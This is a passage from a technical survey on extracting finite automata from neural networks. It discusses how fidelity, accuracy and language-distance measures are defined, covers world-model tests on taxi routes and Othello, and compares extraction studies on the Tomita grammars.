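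Zuurmond encountered this problem with palindromes, strings that read the same backwards. No DFA can recognise exactly the palindromes, so the extracted automaton can only approximate the language. With e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, L* stopped after 96 equivalence queries. The resulting automata generally classified short strings correctly but rejected most long ones. At length 20, only one string in 1,024 is a palindrome, so rejecting every string of that length stays well within the 1% error bound. The errors showed up on a test set with equal numbers of palindromes and other strings at each length, where accuracy fell between lengths 9 and 20.

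An extracted DFA can also pass the test without matching the target language, even when that language is regular. Another of Zuurmond's languages requires the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. In one run, the extracted DFA returned to its start state after a digit out of order, when it should have rejected the string regardless of what followed. This affected only 24 of 8,928 test strings, so the DFA was still approximately correct. Of 200 repeated runs, 119 produced a DFA that matched the target language.

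Zuurmond then lowered d to 0.01 and reports that no run had the error. The effect is surprisingly large, since the change adds only about 160 strings to each equivalence query.

### Other meanings of fidelity

Papers do not use the word "fidelity" consistently. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* defines it as a sum of absolute differences,

Fidelity = Σ |R(x_i) − A(x_i)|,

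where R(x_i) and A(x_i) are the answers of the network and the automaton on the i-th string. If the answers are 0 or 1, this counts the disagreements, so a perfect score is 0 and lower is better. It also grows with the size of the test set. Yet the paper's own tables give 100 as the perfect score, which suggests that they contain percentages of agreement. The paper also counts separately the strings that only the automaton accepts, which it calls type I errors.

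Khmelnitsky and colleagues use a one-sided error measure. Under this measure, one language is approximately correct with respect to another if a random string is unlikely to be in the first but not in the second. This suits their purpose of finding strings that a network accepts and a specification forbids. It would be a poor measure of fidelity, because an automaton that rejects every string would get a perfect score, since it never accepts a string that the network rejects.

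Papers use "accuracy" just as inconsistently. Weiss and colleagues, and Adriaensen and Maene, use it for agreement between the extracted automaton and the network. Wang and colleagues use it for agreement with the target and keep "fidelity" for agreement with the network. Zuurmond states that the aim is to describe the network, not the original language, but judges success against the original language, counting 119 successful runs out of 200.

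## Automaton size and distance from the true machine

Sampled agreement uses only the automaton's answers. A program can also examine the automaton itself and, for an artificial language, compare it with the true machine. The comparison needs no test strings, but it measures accuracy rather than fidelity.

### Checking equivalence exactly

Suppose the target is grammar 4, "no 000", and extraction returns the machine for "no 00". The true machine counts the 0s at the end of the string so far, so its states are 0, 1, 2 and a sink. The extracted machine has states 0, 1 and a sink. A program can run both in parallel by keeping track of pairs of states:

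1. Both machines start in state 0, which gives the pair (0, 0). Both accept.
2. From (0, 0), reading 1 leads back to (0, 0) and reading 0 leads to (1, 1). Both still accept.
3. From (1, 1), reading 1 leads to (0, 0) and reading 0 leads to (2, sink). The true machine accepts and the extracted machine rejects.

The string 00 leads to this last pair. No shorter string separates the machines, because the search visits pairs in order of distance from the start. If the search had visited every reachable pair without finding a conflict, the machines would be equivalent. This example has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, and only six are reachable.

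Two machines with m and n states have mn pairs of states, so the shortest string on which they differ has at most mn − 1 symbols. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives a much better bound, m + n − 2, which is the best possible. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves this bound by grouping all m + n states, with two states in the same group if no string of up to i symbols separates them. At i = 0 there are two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each time i grows by one, either some group splits or the grouping never changes again. There are at most m + n groups, so the splitting ends by i = m + n − 2. If the two start states are still in the same group then, no string separates them.

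Two small machines reach the bound. The first has two states and accepts strings of even length. The second has three states and accepts strings whose length leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 3. They agree on lengths 0, 1 and 2 and first differ at length 3, which equals the bound of 2 + 3 − 2.

The bound also shows when exhaustive testing proves that two machines are equivalent. Agreement on every string of up to six symbols, one of the counts in *Tensorized Automata*, is proof if the machines have at most eight states in total. For two five-state machines, the test must cover every string of up to eight symbols.

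A small automaton can describe an error more helpfully than the shortest string on which two machines differ. In *Deciding minimal distinguishing DFAs is NP-complete*, Martens (2023) gives two machines whose shortest difference is a string of seven a's. A simpler explanation is that one machine accepts every string of odd length and the other does not, which a two-state automaton can express. Finding the shortest string takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest such automaton is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

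### How far apart two languages are

The equivalence check gives the same verdict on an automaton that is wrong about one string and an automaton that is wrong about half of them. A simple way to grade the error is the share of strings of length n on which the machines differ:

d_n = (number of length-n strings that exactly one machine accepts) / (number of length-n strings).

A program can count exactly how many strings of length n the extracted automaton and the true machine classify differently. It tracks pairs of states, one from each machine, and starts with a count of 1 at the pair of starting states. At each step, it passes every pair's count to the pairs reached by each possible symbol. After n steps, it sums the counts at the pairs where one state accepts and the other rejects. The work grows in proportion to n, although the number of strings grows exponentially.

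In the example, every string without 00 also has no 000, so the number of strings on which the machines differ is the larger accepted count minus the smaller. Of the 1,024 strings of length 10, 504 have no 000 and 144 have no 00, so the machines differ on 360, or 35%.

Another option is to divide by the number of strings that at least one machine accepts. This is the Jaccard distance, a standard measure for finite sets:

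| Length | "No 000" accepts | "No 00" accepts | Share of all strings that differ | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 13 | 34% | 46% |
| 10 | 504 | 144 | 35% | 71% |
| 20 | 223,317 | 17,711 | 20% | 92% |
| 50 | About 1.9 × 10^13 | About 3.3 × 10^10 | 1.7% | 99.8% |

The share of all strings on which the two machines disagree shrinks with length because both reject most long strings. At length 50 this share is close to 0, but the Jaccard distance between the machines is close to 1. The Jaccard distance excludes strings that both machines reject, so it also shows how poor an approximation the reject-everything machine is, with a distance of 1 from grammar 7 at every length.

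Both measures depend on the chosen length. Parker, Yancey and Yancey (2016), in *Regular Language Distance and Entropy*, looked for a single number that covers all lengths. The distance at length n may never settle as n grows. For example, the languages of all strings of a's and of even-length strings of a's have distance 0 at even lengths and 1 at odd lengths. Counting all strings up to length n does not always help, because over two symbols the distance between the language of all strings and that of even-length strings alternates between values near 1/3 and 2/3.

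Parker and colleagues therefore average the cumulative distances for limits 1 to n, then let n grow. They prove that this average always converges, but also that it is usually 0 or 1. The reason is exponential growth. Write h(L) for the entropy of a language, here the growth rate

h(L) = lim log₂(number of strings in L with up to n symbols) / n.

The averaged distance is 1 if the number of strings that both machines accept grows more slowly with length than the number that at least one accepts, and 0 if the number on which they differ grows more slowly than that. Values in between require all three counts to grow at the same rate. For example, the distance between grammar 6 and a machine that accepts everything is 2/3. The growth rates for "no 000" and "no 00" are 0.88 and 0.69, so their distance is 1, the same as for two machines with no strings in common.

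The alternative that Parker and colleagues prefer is the entropy sum, which adds the growth rates of the two kinds of error:

H_S = h(strings only the first accepts) + h(strings only the second accepts).

A program can compute the entropy sum in polynomial time from the eigenvalues of the machines' transition matrices. The sum is 0.88 for the example, but it is also 0.88 between "no 000" and a machine that rejects everything. The number of strings accepted by grammars 1, 2 and 7 grows at most polynomially with length, so all their entropies are 0, and the entropy sum puts these three languages at distance 0 from each other and from the reject-everything machine.

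None of these measures accounts for how similar the strings are. Parker and colleagues give the example of two languages, one with an a followed by any number of a's and the other with a b followed by any number of a's. The languages share no string, yet changing the first symbol turns one into the other. An edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced symbols, can capture this similarity, depending on how it is defined. The smallest number of edits between any string of one language and any string of the other is 0 whenever the languages share a string, as all seven Tomita languages do because they contain the empty string. The largest number of edits that any string of one language needs to become a string of the other is more informative.

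| Measure | "No 000" against "no 00" | Differences that do not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strings at length 10 | 35% | Those at other lengths |
| Jaccard distance at length 10 | 71% | Those at other lengths |
| Averaged Jaccard distance | 1 | Those on a set that grows more slowly than the union |
| Entropy sum | 0.88 | Those on a set that grows only polynomially |
| Fewest edits between any two strings | 0 | All, once the languages share a string |
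| Most edits needed at length 10 | 3, from "no 000" into "no 00" | How many strings contain errors |

d_n and the Jaccard distance at several stated lengths are the most useful of these for scoring an extraction, because they show how the error changes with length.

### Comparing states and transitions

A structural comparison is based on the automata's states and transitions rather than the languages they accept. If two minimal DFAs are equivalent, their states match one to one. If they are not, a program can still match some states and count the transitions that agree, but this count is a poor guide to behaviour. For example, the minimal DFAs for strings with an odd number of 1s and strings with an even number have the same states and transitions, but they disagree on every string because they differ in which state accepts.

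The two versions of grammar 3 differ by a single transition, but their Jaccard distance is 12% at length 10 and 44% at length 20. A count of matching transitions would be the same at both lengths, since it does not depend on how often strings use that transition.

Two automata can also differ widely in structure while behaving almost identically. For example, the 41-state machine for parity with a length limit of 20 agrees with the two-state parity machine on every string of up to 20 symbols.

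### The number of states

The number of states is the easiest structural measure to report, but it means little until the automaton is minimal. Minimisation removes the states that no string reaches, then merges the states that no continuation separates (*An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic*, 2010). Before minimisation, the count depends partly on the extraction method. A clustering method with 50 clusters may return 50 states for a language that needs two. Afterwards, the count depends only on the language, as long as the sink state is always counted or always left out.

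Researchers also use the number of states as a measure of readability, because a person can follow a diagram with five states but not one with 5,000. The measure is rough because it leaves out the number of transitions, which is the number of states times the number of symbols. A five-state machine over the 38 symbols of the email-address example has 190 transitions. Many of them may share an arrow in the diagram, but how many do depends on the language.

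If the extracted automaton and the true machine have different numbers of states after minimisation, the automaton has not recovered the target language. An automaton with too few states must reach the same state on two strings that the target language distinguishes, so it will misclassify one of them when some suffix is added to both. The extraction may have stopped too early or merged too many states, or the network may have learned a simpler language.

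An automaton with too many states separates strings that are equivalent in the target. The extra states can come from a clustering that divides the hidden states too finely, or they can accurately record the network's mistakes, as with the 41 states above. L* with genuine counterexamples never returns more states than the network's language needs, so if its automaton is larger than the true machine, the network's language differs from the target.

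The right number of states proves nothing by itself, as the two versions of grammar 3 show.

### Looking for the true machine's states in a network

A network can also make the mistake of treating different states as one, or one state as several. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures both errors without extracting an automaton, by comparing the network's answers directly with a known true machine.

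Vafa and colleagues use generative networks, which assign a probability to each possible next token (the basic unit of the model's input and output) given a sequence. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every token in it a probability above a small threshold ε, usually 0.01. They assume that every state of the true machine except the sink is accepting, so a sequence is valid until it breaks a rule. Grammar 4 has this form.

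A common check is the next-token test, which counts how often the network's most probable next token is valid. A network that accepted exactly the valid tokens after every valid sequence would have recovered the whole language, but nearly meeting this condition shows much less. For grammar 4, a network that always gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.4 scores 100%, because its top choice is always 1, which is always valid. Yet the network has no memory and can produce the invalid string 000.

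Vafa and colleagues use a larger example, a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. When the board has 1,000 rows, a model that gives each column equal probability outputs a valid move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Longer continuations are needed to expose such models, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that they exist. The measures build on it in four steps.

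For two states q₁ and q₂ of the true machine, the **boundary** is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂. "Shortest" means that everything before the last token is valid from both. In grammar 4, the sequences 1 and 10 lead to different states. Either symbol may follow either sequence, so a single token cannot distinguish the states. But 00 may follow 1 and not 10, so the boundary is {00}. The network's boundary is the set of shortest continuations that it accepts after one sequence but not after the other.

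Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first sequence but not after the second. Boundary precision is the share of the network's boundary that is valid from q₁ but not from q₂. The memoryless network accepts 00 after both 1 and 10, so its recall is 0.

Sequence compression tests whether a network allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. The true boundary between such sequences is empty, so any continuation that the network accepts after only one of them is an error. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations after the first sequence and check whether the network also accepts them after the second. A pair scores 0 if any continuation fails and 1 otherwise. More samples can only reveal more failures, so the published scores are upper estimates.

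**Sequence distinction.** Here the sequences lead to different states, and the score consists of the average boundary precision and recall.

Reporting only compression or only distinction recall would be misleading. The memoryless network has perfect compression because it treats all sequences alike, but its distinction recall is 0.

### Taxi routes, Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives the origin and destination, then lists turns such as north or southwest. A state is the current intersection together with the destination, so the true machine has about 21 million states. One transformer was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths under simulated traffic, and one on random walks.

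| Training routes | Next-token test | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The next-token scores are rounded and cannot be used to rank the networks, but the new measures can. The detour results support the ranking. This test sometimes replaces the network's choice with a random legal turn, so the network has to find another route. Replacing only 1% of the turns cut the shortest-path network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

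The random-walk network almost always separates different states but splits half of the states that it should treat as one. An automaton with the same fault would have too many states. Comparing only single next tokens would have hidden this fault, because the network's compression score on that test is 100%.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes imply. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds a false street only when a route requires one. For the random-walk network, the map included streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one. But the map depends on choices such as the longest street allowed. With one setting, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the network's 6,400 routes.

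The other experiments show the same gap. On the board game Othello, a network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. Both do well on the older tests. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. They write that no model scored above 0.40 on compression, although their table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can score perfectly on a task and still judge equivalent states inconsistently.

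### Later use and objections

The scores depend heavily on the threshold ε. Vafa and colleagues report these values for the random-walk network in a smaller set of trials:

| ε | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that no threshold makes the network's map coherent. That is fair if coherent means perfect, but scores of 0.79 and 0.97 would indicate a network far closer to the true machine than scores of 0.46 and 1.00, even though both rows describe the same network.

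Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to this "ad hoc" threshold and test soundness instead. A model is sound if, after every legal sequence, the move it chooses is legal. They trained 24 chess models and played against them, and none was sound. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 67% of games against random play and in 97% against an opponent that chose moves to provoke one. Soundness needs no threshold and no finite-state true machine. But it only rules out illegal output and doesn't test whether a model can produce all the legal output. For grammar 4, a model that always writes 1 is sound.

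Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, compared four ways of training a transformer on the taxi data. All four models scored 100% on the next-token test, but their compression ranged from 0.32 to 0.71. The method that also trains the network to predict its own next hidden state had the highest compression and tied for the most valid routes under detours, at 95%. Compression was only loosely related to performance under detours. The model with a compression of 0.32 produced 87% valid routes, slightly more than the 85% from the ordinary transformer, which had a compression of 0.65.

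*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) keeps the names "compression" and "distinction" but defines compression as the overlap between the sets of neurons that two sequences activate, and distinction as 1 minus that overlap. These scores are not comparable with the original ones, because two sequences can activate different neurons and still allow the same continuations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other co-authors repeatedly fit a model to small synthetic datasets and check whether what it learns is consistent with the true states.

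*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) presents the most direct challenge, because it examines the random-walk taxi network itself. The researchers could read the current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The network also uses this information. When they edited the activations to indicate a different intersection, its next move was correct for the new location in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% for edits towards random intersections.

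Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, both routes led to activations that indicated the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from 1–4 moves away to 61–99, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, and illegal moves became more common. Long continuations led the network into situations that were rare in training, where it lost track of its position. Strengthening the position signal throughout raised the overall compression score from 0.524 to 0.691.

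A low compression score does not show that the network lacks a map, and the score depends on the length of the continuations as well as on the two routes. The failures are still part of the network's behaviour. If the network accepts a continuation after one route but not after the other, the routes belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes of the network's language, and a completely faithful automaton needs separate states for them. An extraction method that clusters activations could merge the two routes, because both indicate the same intersection, while a query-based method that found the continuation would have to keep them separate.

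## Controlled comparisons on the Tomita grammars

In a controlled comparison, researchers train many networks on the same known languages and change one factor at a time, such as the network type, random starting point, length of training or extraction method. If the extracted automata differ, the changed factor is the likely cause. The Tomita grammars suit this design because the networks can be small and a program can check every extracted automaton against the correct one.

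Most of these experiments score the automaton against the target, not against the network, but the scores still limit what the fidelity can be. Suppose the network is right on a share a of the test strings and the automaton on a share b. There are only two possible answers, so network and automaton agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. It follows that

|a + b − 1| ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

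If the network and the extracted automaton are each right on 90% of the strings, fidelity can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If the automaton is right on every string, fidelity equals the network's accuracy, so an extraction method with a bias towards small machines can score 100% against the target and still have low fidelity when the network is poor.

The networks differ mainly in how they combine the current symbol with the hidden state. An Elman network, the simplest kind, adds a contribution from each. A second-order network has a separate weight matrix for each symbol, much as a DFA has a separate set of transitions for each. The multiplicative-integration network (MI-RNN) approximates this with fewer weights. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) have gates, learned values that control how much of the old state to keep.

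The largest study is *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, by Dave and colleagues. Its conclusion about the best extraction method is the opposite of the one in Marzouk's master's thesis, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*.

| Study | Networks | Extraction | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2017 | Second-order, 10 per grammar | k-means | Accuracy, success rate |
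| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | Seven designs, 10 of each per grammar | k-means | Accuracy, success rate |
| Weiss and colleagues, 2018 | GRU, one per grammar | L* | Recovery |
| Marzouk, 2020 | Six designs in three sizes, 5 of each per grammar | Equal intervals, k-means, L* | Recovery |
| Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022 | Elman, one per grammar | State merging, k-means | Agreement with the network |
| Dave and colleagues, 2024 | Four designs in five sizes, 10 of each per grammar | Clustering, L* | Accuracy, its spread, number of states |

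### Perfect automata from networks that fail on long strings

In their 2017 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained second-order networks for different lengths of time and extracted an automaton from each. The training strings had 3 to 15 symbols. For a harder test, they drew 100,000 strings of 200 symbols. The table gives the results after the longest training they report for each grammar. (Their own tables call these numbers errors, but higher is better.)

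| Grammar | Passes through the training data | Network, short strings | Network, 200 symbols | Automaton, 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 100% | 0.44% | 100% |
| 2 | 700 | 97% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 70 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 70 | 100% | 0.78% | 100% |
| 5 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 270 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 140 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Since the automata match the target grammar on all the long strings, their fidelity to the network there equals the network's accuracy, which is 2% or less for grammars 1, 2 and 4. The automata for these grammars would be nearly useless for predicting how the network classifies a long string.

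The score also doesn't reflect large differences between networks. On grammar 3, the networks from the seven training lengths correctly classified 9%, 55%, 51%, 81%, 100%, 96% and 86% of the long strings, while the automaton scored 100% every time.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, even about the target. Wang and colleagues kept the natural proportions of accepted and rejected strings, and only about one in 17 million strings of length 200 belongs to grammar 4. A sample of 100,000 will almost certainly contain none, so an automaton that rejects everything would also score 100%. Grammars 1, 2, 3 and 7 have the same problem.

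Clustering can also fail on a good network. After 40 passes on grammar 7, the network was right on 94% of the long strings and the automaton on 0.2%, so fidelity was about 6%. After 60 passes, both scored 100%.

Wang and colleagues also describe cases where a wrong automaton does better than its network. They trained networks with only nine hidden units on grammars 3 and 4 until the networks classified all the short test strings correctly. The extracted automata were wrong, with accuracies of 93% and 98% on those strings. On strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more mistakes as length increased while the automata made fewer, so the automata became more accurate than the networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could help networks handle long sequences.

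They also point out that the share of rejected strings rises with length, which weakens the result considerably. On grammar 4, the accuracy of an automaton that rejects every string would also rise, from 79% at length 20 to almost 100% at length 200.

### Success rates by grammar and type of network

Kolen argued in 1994 that extraction might be unreliable in principle. Tiny differences between hidden states can grow with each symbol, so two strings in the same cluster may later end up far apart. To test how much the initial hidden state matters, Wang and colleagues trained ten second-order networks per grammar, each with a random initial state. They then ran k-means on each network with every number of clusters K from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions per grammar.

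With fewer than eight clusters, accuracy was low and varied widely on all grammars except 1 and 2. With enough clusters, it varied much less. Wang and colleagues take this as an answer to Kolen, but they had trained all ten networks to 100% accuracy on the test strings. The result therefore applies to successful networks with different starting points, not to networks whose hidden states are still unstable.

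All extractions on grammar 1 reached 100% test accuracy, as did half of those on grammar 3 and 75% on average. An automaton built from three or four clusters cannot have the five states that grammars 3 and 7 need, so two of the 13 settings had to fail on them. The success rate therefore depends partly on which values of K the researchers chose.

Whether extraction worked also depended on network size. On grammar 3, it failed at every K for networks with five hidden units and worked at most values of K for networks with more than 20.

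In the 2018 comparative study, Wang and colleagues applied the same procedure to Elman and second-order networks, with two activation functions each, and to MI-RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. All of them reached 100% accuracy on the training strings, and LSTMs and GRUs learned fastest. However, only second-order networks and MI-RNNs produced a correct automaton on grammars 5 and 6. On the other grammars, except grammar 1, success rates rarely exceeded 50%.

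Average accuracy can hide these failures. On grammar 2, automata extracted from Elman networks averaged close to 100% accuracy, but only about 10% of them were correct.

Wang and colleagues suggest that LSTMs and GRUs may store their states in a form that simple distances do not separate but the gates can decode. K-means would then group together hidden vectors that the network treats as different. This fits the results, because the networks had learned their training data perfectly and the problems appeared only at extraction. Wang and colleagues did not try another extraction method on the same networks, so their results cannot show whether LSTMs are hard to describe with automata in general or whether their hidden vectors are just hard to cluster.

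Differences in hidden size also complicate the comparison with Elman networks. Wang and colleagues gave all designs about the same number of parameters, so the size of the hidden vector varied by design. On grammar 5, a second-order network reaches the chosen 30,100 parameters with 100 hidden units, while an Elman network needs about 170. K-means therefore had to cluster vectors with more dimensions for the Elman networks. LSTMs and GRUs need fewer than 100 units, so hidden size does not explain why they failed.

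In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues measured fidelity directly. They flipped the labels of four training strings, trained each type of network on grammars 3, 4 and 7, and extracted one automaton from each network with K = 20. Fidelity was between 0.89 and 1.00 for every type except the MI-RNN, which scored 0.98, 0.69 and 0.40. They conclude that MI-RNNs are more sensitive to noise in the training data. But the MI-RNNs still classified about 99% of the strings correctly, so the noise had barely affected their answers. The low fidelity came from the extraction, which improved when Wang and colleagues increased K. Each network had only one trial, so these figures are little evidence of how often this happens.

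### Query learning and larger networks

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues tested L* on one network per grammar, each a two-layer GRU with 100 hidden units. Six networks classified every development string correctly, and the one for grammar 6 classified 99.94% correctly. L* recovered the true automaton from each network in under two seconds. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how much results vary between seeds, because it used only one network per grammar.

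The grammar 6 result is also a small example of extraction recovering the true machine without complete fidelity to the network. The equivalence check accepted that machine even though the network makes some mistakes.

Marzouk compared extraction methods on the same networks. These were LSTMs, GRUs, and first-order and second-order networks with two activation functions each, in sizes of 50, 100 and 150 hidden units. Marzouk trained each five times and kept only networks with more than 99% accuracy in training and 85% on test strings. The extraction methods were the older division of the hidden space into equal intervals, k-means, and L* with Weiss and colleagues' published program.

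The thesis gives success rates for grammars 1, 4 and 7. Averaged over these grammars and all six network designs, with 15 clusters for k-means, they are:

| Hidden units | k-means | L* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 98% |
| 100 | 67% | 92% |
| 150 | 44% | 83% |

L* did at least as well as k-means in all 54 combinations of design, size and grammar. The equal-interval method almost never succeeded and ran out of memory on LSTMs and GRUs with 100 or more units.

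Each success rate is based on five training runs, so one run changes it by 20 percentage points. The decline with size is more reliable because it appears for both methods and in most designs. It is much steeper for k-means, which must find clusters in the hidden space, than for L*, whose membership queries use only the network's outputs. Together with Wang and colleagues' failures at five hidden units, this suggests that k-means works best on networks of moderate size. However, the two studies trained their networks differently, and neither covers the whole range of sizes.

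The ranking of the grammars changes too. K-means recovered the five-state machine for grammar 7 in 79% of runs and the two-state machine for grammar 1 in only 63%. In the 2017 experiments, grammar 1 had a success rate of 100%. A success rate therefore depends on the combination of grammar, network and method, and does not transfer easily when one of them changes.

Marzouk finds the high success rates surprising because training on a limited sample loses information about the language, yet extraction often recovers the language exactly. Marzouk considers the small size of the grammars as a possible reason. The only information extraction adds is the assumption that the language is regular, and the results reflect the small-machine bias.

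### Training after the network is already correct

Merrill and Tsilivis trained an Elman network with 100 hidden units for each grammar, using 100,000 strings of 100 symbols. They built each automaton from 300 strings of 10 symbols and tested it on 1,000 strings of 0 to 50 symbols. Both state merging and k-means recovered grammars 1 to 6 every time. On grammar 7, state merging recovered the true machine in three of five runs and averaged 99.62%, while k-means gave only the one-state machine described earlier. The runs differ only in their extraction strings, so their spread does not measure how much networks vary.

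Marzouk's success rate with k-means on grammar 7 was 79%, so the failure may come from this network or from the short strings used for extraction.

Merrill and Tsilivis trained the networks for 22 passes through the data, although the networks reached 100% accuracy on the development strings within one or two. For grammar 6, state merging needed far fewer strings to recover the automaton from the network after 20 passes than after 2, even though its accuracy was perfect both times.

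Merrill and Tsilivis also counted states during training. On grammars 1 to 6, the number of states after merging but before minimisation tended to fall as training continued, with some sharp temporary rises. After minimisation, the automata reached the size of the true machine. They call the decline "implicit merging", because training seems to bring together hidden states that serve the same purpose.

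Their tentative explanation is saturation. The weights kept growing during the extra training, which pushes each hidden unit's value towards −1 or 1. A network whose units can only take these two values has finitely many states and is therefore a DFA. Strings that the language treats alike then tend to reach the same hidden state, which a method that merges nearby states can find more easily.

This simplifies the network's internal states but doesn't necessarily change its outputs, which were already correct on the development strings. L* would probably benefit less, because it mostly relies on those outputs. The smaller automaton is therefore not evidence that the network learned a simpler language late in training.

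van Rossem and Saxe offer a mathematical account of merging, based on the parity experiment in which the extracted automaton first grew into a tree and then became finite. They consider two strings whose hidden states are already close together. If the correct answers after both strings are always the same, moving the two states closer can be the quickest way for training to reduce the error. Their model predicts that the states merge only if those answers agree for every continuation in the training data and

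C < N·G^(n−m).

Here N is the number of continuations in the data, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G describes how much the network shrinks distances at the start of training, and C depends on the network's design. Because G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m, so long strings merge first. The states for short strings can remain separate even if the language does not distinguish those strings. This is one reason to minimise an automaton before counting its states.

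In the parity experiment, the network became correct on long strings only once its states had merged, whereas Merrill and Tsilivis saw merging continue after their networks were correct on such strings. Their first checkpoints come after at least 100,000 training strings, so they may have missed an earlier phase.

van Rossem and Saxe also argue that a finite automaton that fits the training data must be correct at every length, provided that the data include all strings as long as the true machine has states. For parity that means two symbols, which is not enough. A three-state automaton that counts 1s modulo 3 and accepts on a count of one is right on every string of up to two symbols but wrong on 111. Their actual training set, with every string of up to 10 symbols, guarantees correctness if the learned automaton has at most 10 states.

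### What 3,600 networks show about clustering and L*

Dave and colleagues measured stability, meaning how much the results change when only the random seed changes. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, MI-RNNs and a second-order network called O2RNN, with ten seeds for every setting. Each network had one to five times as many hidden units as the true machine had states, so the networks for the Tomita grammars had between 2 and 25 units, and the smallest had 21 parameters.

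This design gives 1,400 networks for the seven grammars. Dave and colleagues partially trained another 1,400 and trained 800 more on four languages of nested brackets, for a total of 3,600. The body of the paper gives 3,200, which is the total with only two bracket languages. The results cover four, so 3,600 is probably right.

They extracted one automaton from each network with L* and five with clustering, increasing the number of clusters each time. This produced 3,600 automata from L* and 18,000 from clustering. For each network, they kept the clustering automaton that performed best on a validation set, which gave clustering five attempts to L*'s one. If the validation labels came from the grammar, as the training labels did, this selection also favoured automata close to the target.

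The test sets for each grammar had 2,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols and 2,000 strings of 51 to 100 symbols. On the fully trained networks, L* and clustering gave automata with similar accuracy and spread across seeds, but the automata differed greatly in size. For grammar 5, whose true machine has four states, the largest L* automata had more than 200 states for LSTMs, GRUs and O2RNNs and about 150 for MI-RNNs. Clustering gave automata with fewer than 10 states for most seeds.

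The abstract of the paper links automata of more than 100 states, on grammars 5 and 6, to partial training. Yet the figures of 150 and 200 come from the main results on grammar 5, not from the partially trained set. A likely reason is that many of the "fully trained" networks had not learned their language. On grammar 6, with twice as many hidden units as states, network accuracy had these standard deviations across the ten seeds:

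| Network | Standard deviation of accuracy, grammar 6 |
|---|---|
| O2RNN | 0% |
| LSTM | 15.81% |
| GRU | 23.85% |
| MI-RNN | 26.35% |

If nine networks score 100% and one scores 50%, the standard deviation is 15.81%. If five score 100% and five score 50%, it is 26.35%. One LSTM in ten and half of the MI-RNNs therefore apparently did no better than chance, although the paper does not list the individual scores. A comparison of perfectly trained networks would have to exclude these.

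For the partially trained set, Dave and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy passed 85%, and no network exceeded 90%. L* failed to produce valid automata for LSTMs and GRUs on grammars 3 and 7, and its results varied widely on grammars 5 and 6. Clustering was more stable, especially with O2RNNs. Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the better method for imperfect networks and write that L* requires a network with 100% accuracy.

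That requirement only makes sense if the goal is to recover the target, since L* can query a network of any accuracy. Zhou's conflict between accuracy and fidelity applies here. If a network is right on 87% of the test strings, a perfect copy of it has 87% accuracy. The true machine has 100% accuracy but only 87% fidelity, and the study would rate it higher than the copy.

The stability measure has the same weakness. A program that ignored the network and always returned the true machine would have perfect accuracy, the right number of states and no variation between seeds.

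L* with genuine counterexamples never returns more states than the network's language requires, so a result of 200 states on grammar 5 means that the network distinguishes at least 200 classes of strings. An automaton with fewer than 10 states, extracted from the same network by clustering, must therefore classify some strings differently from the network. Such strings may be rare, since the small and large automata had similar accuracy.

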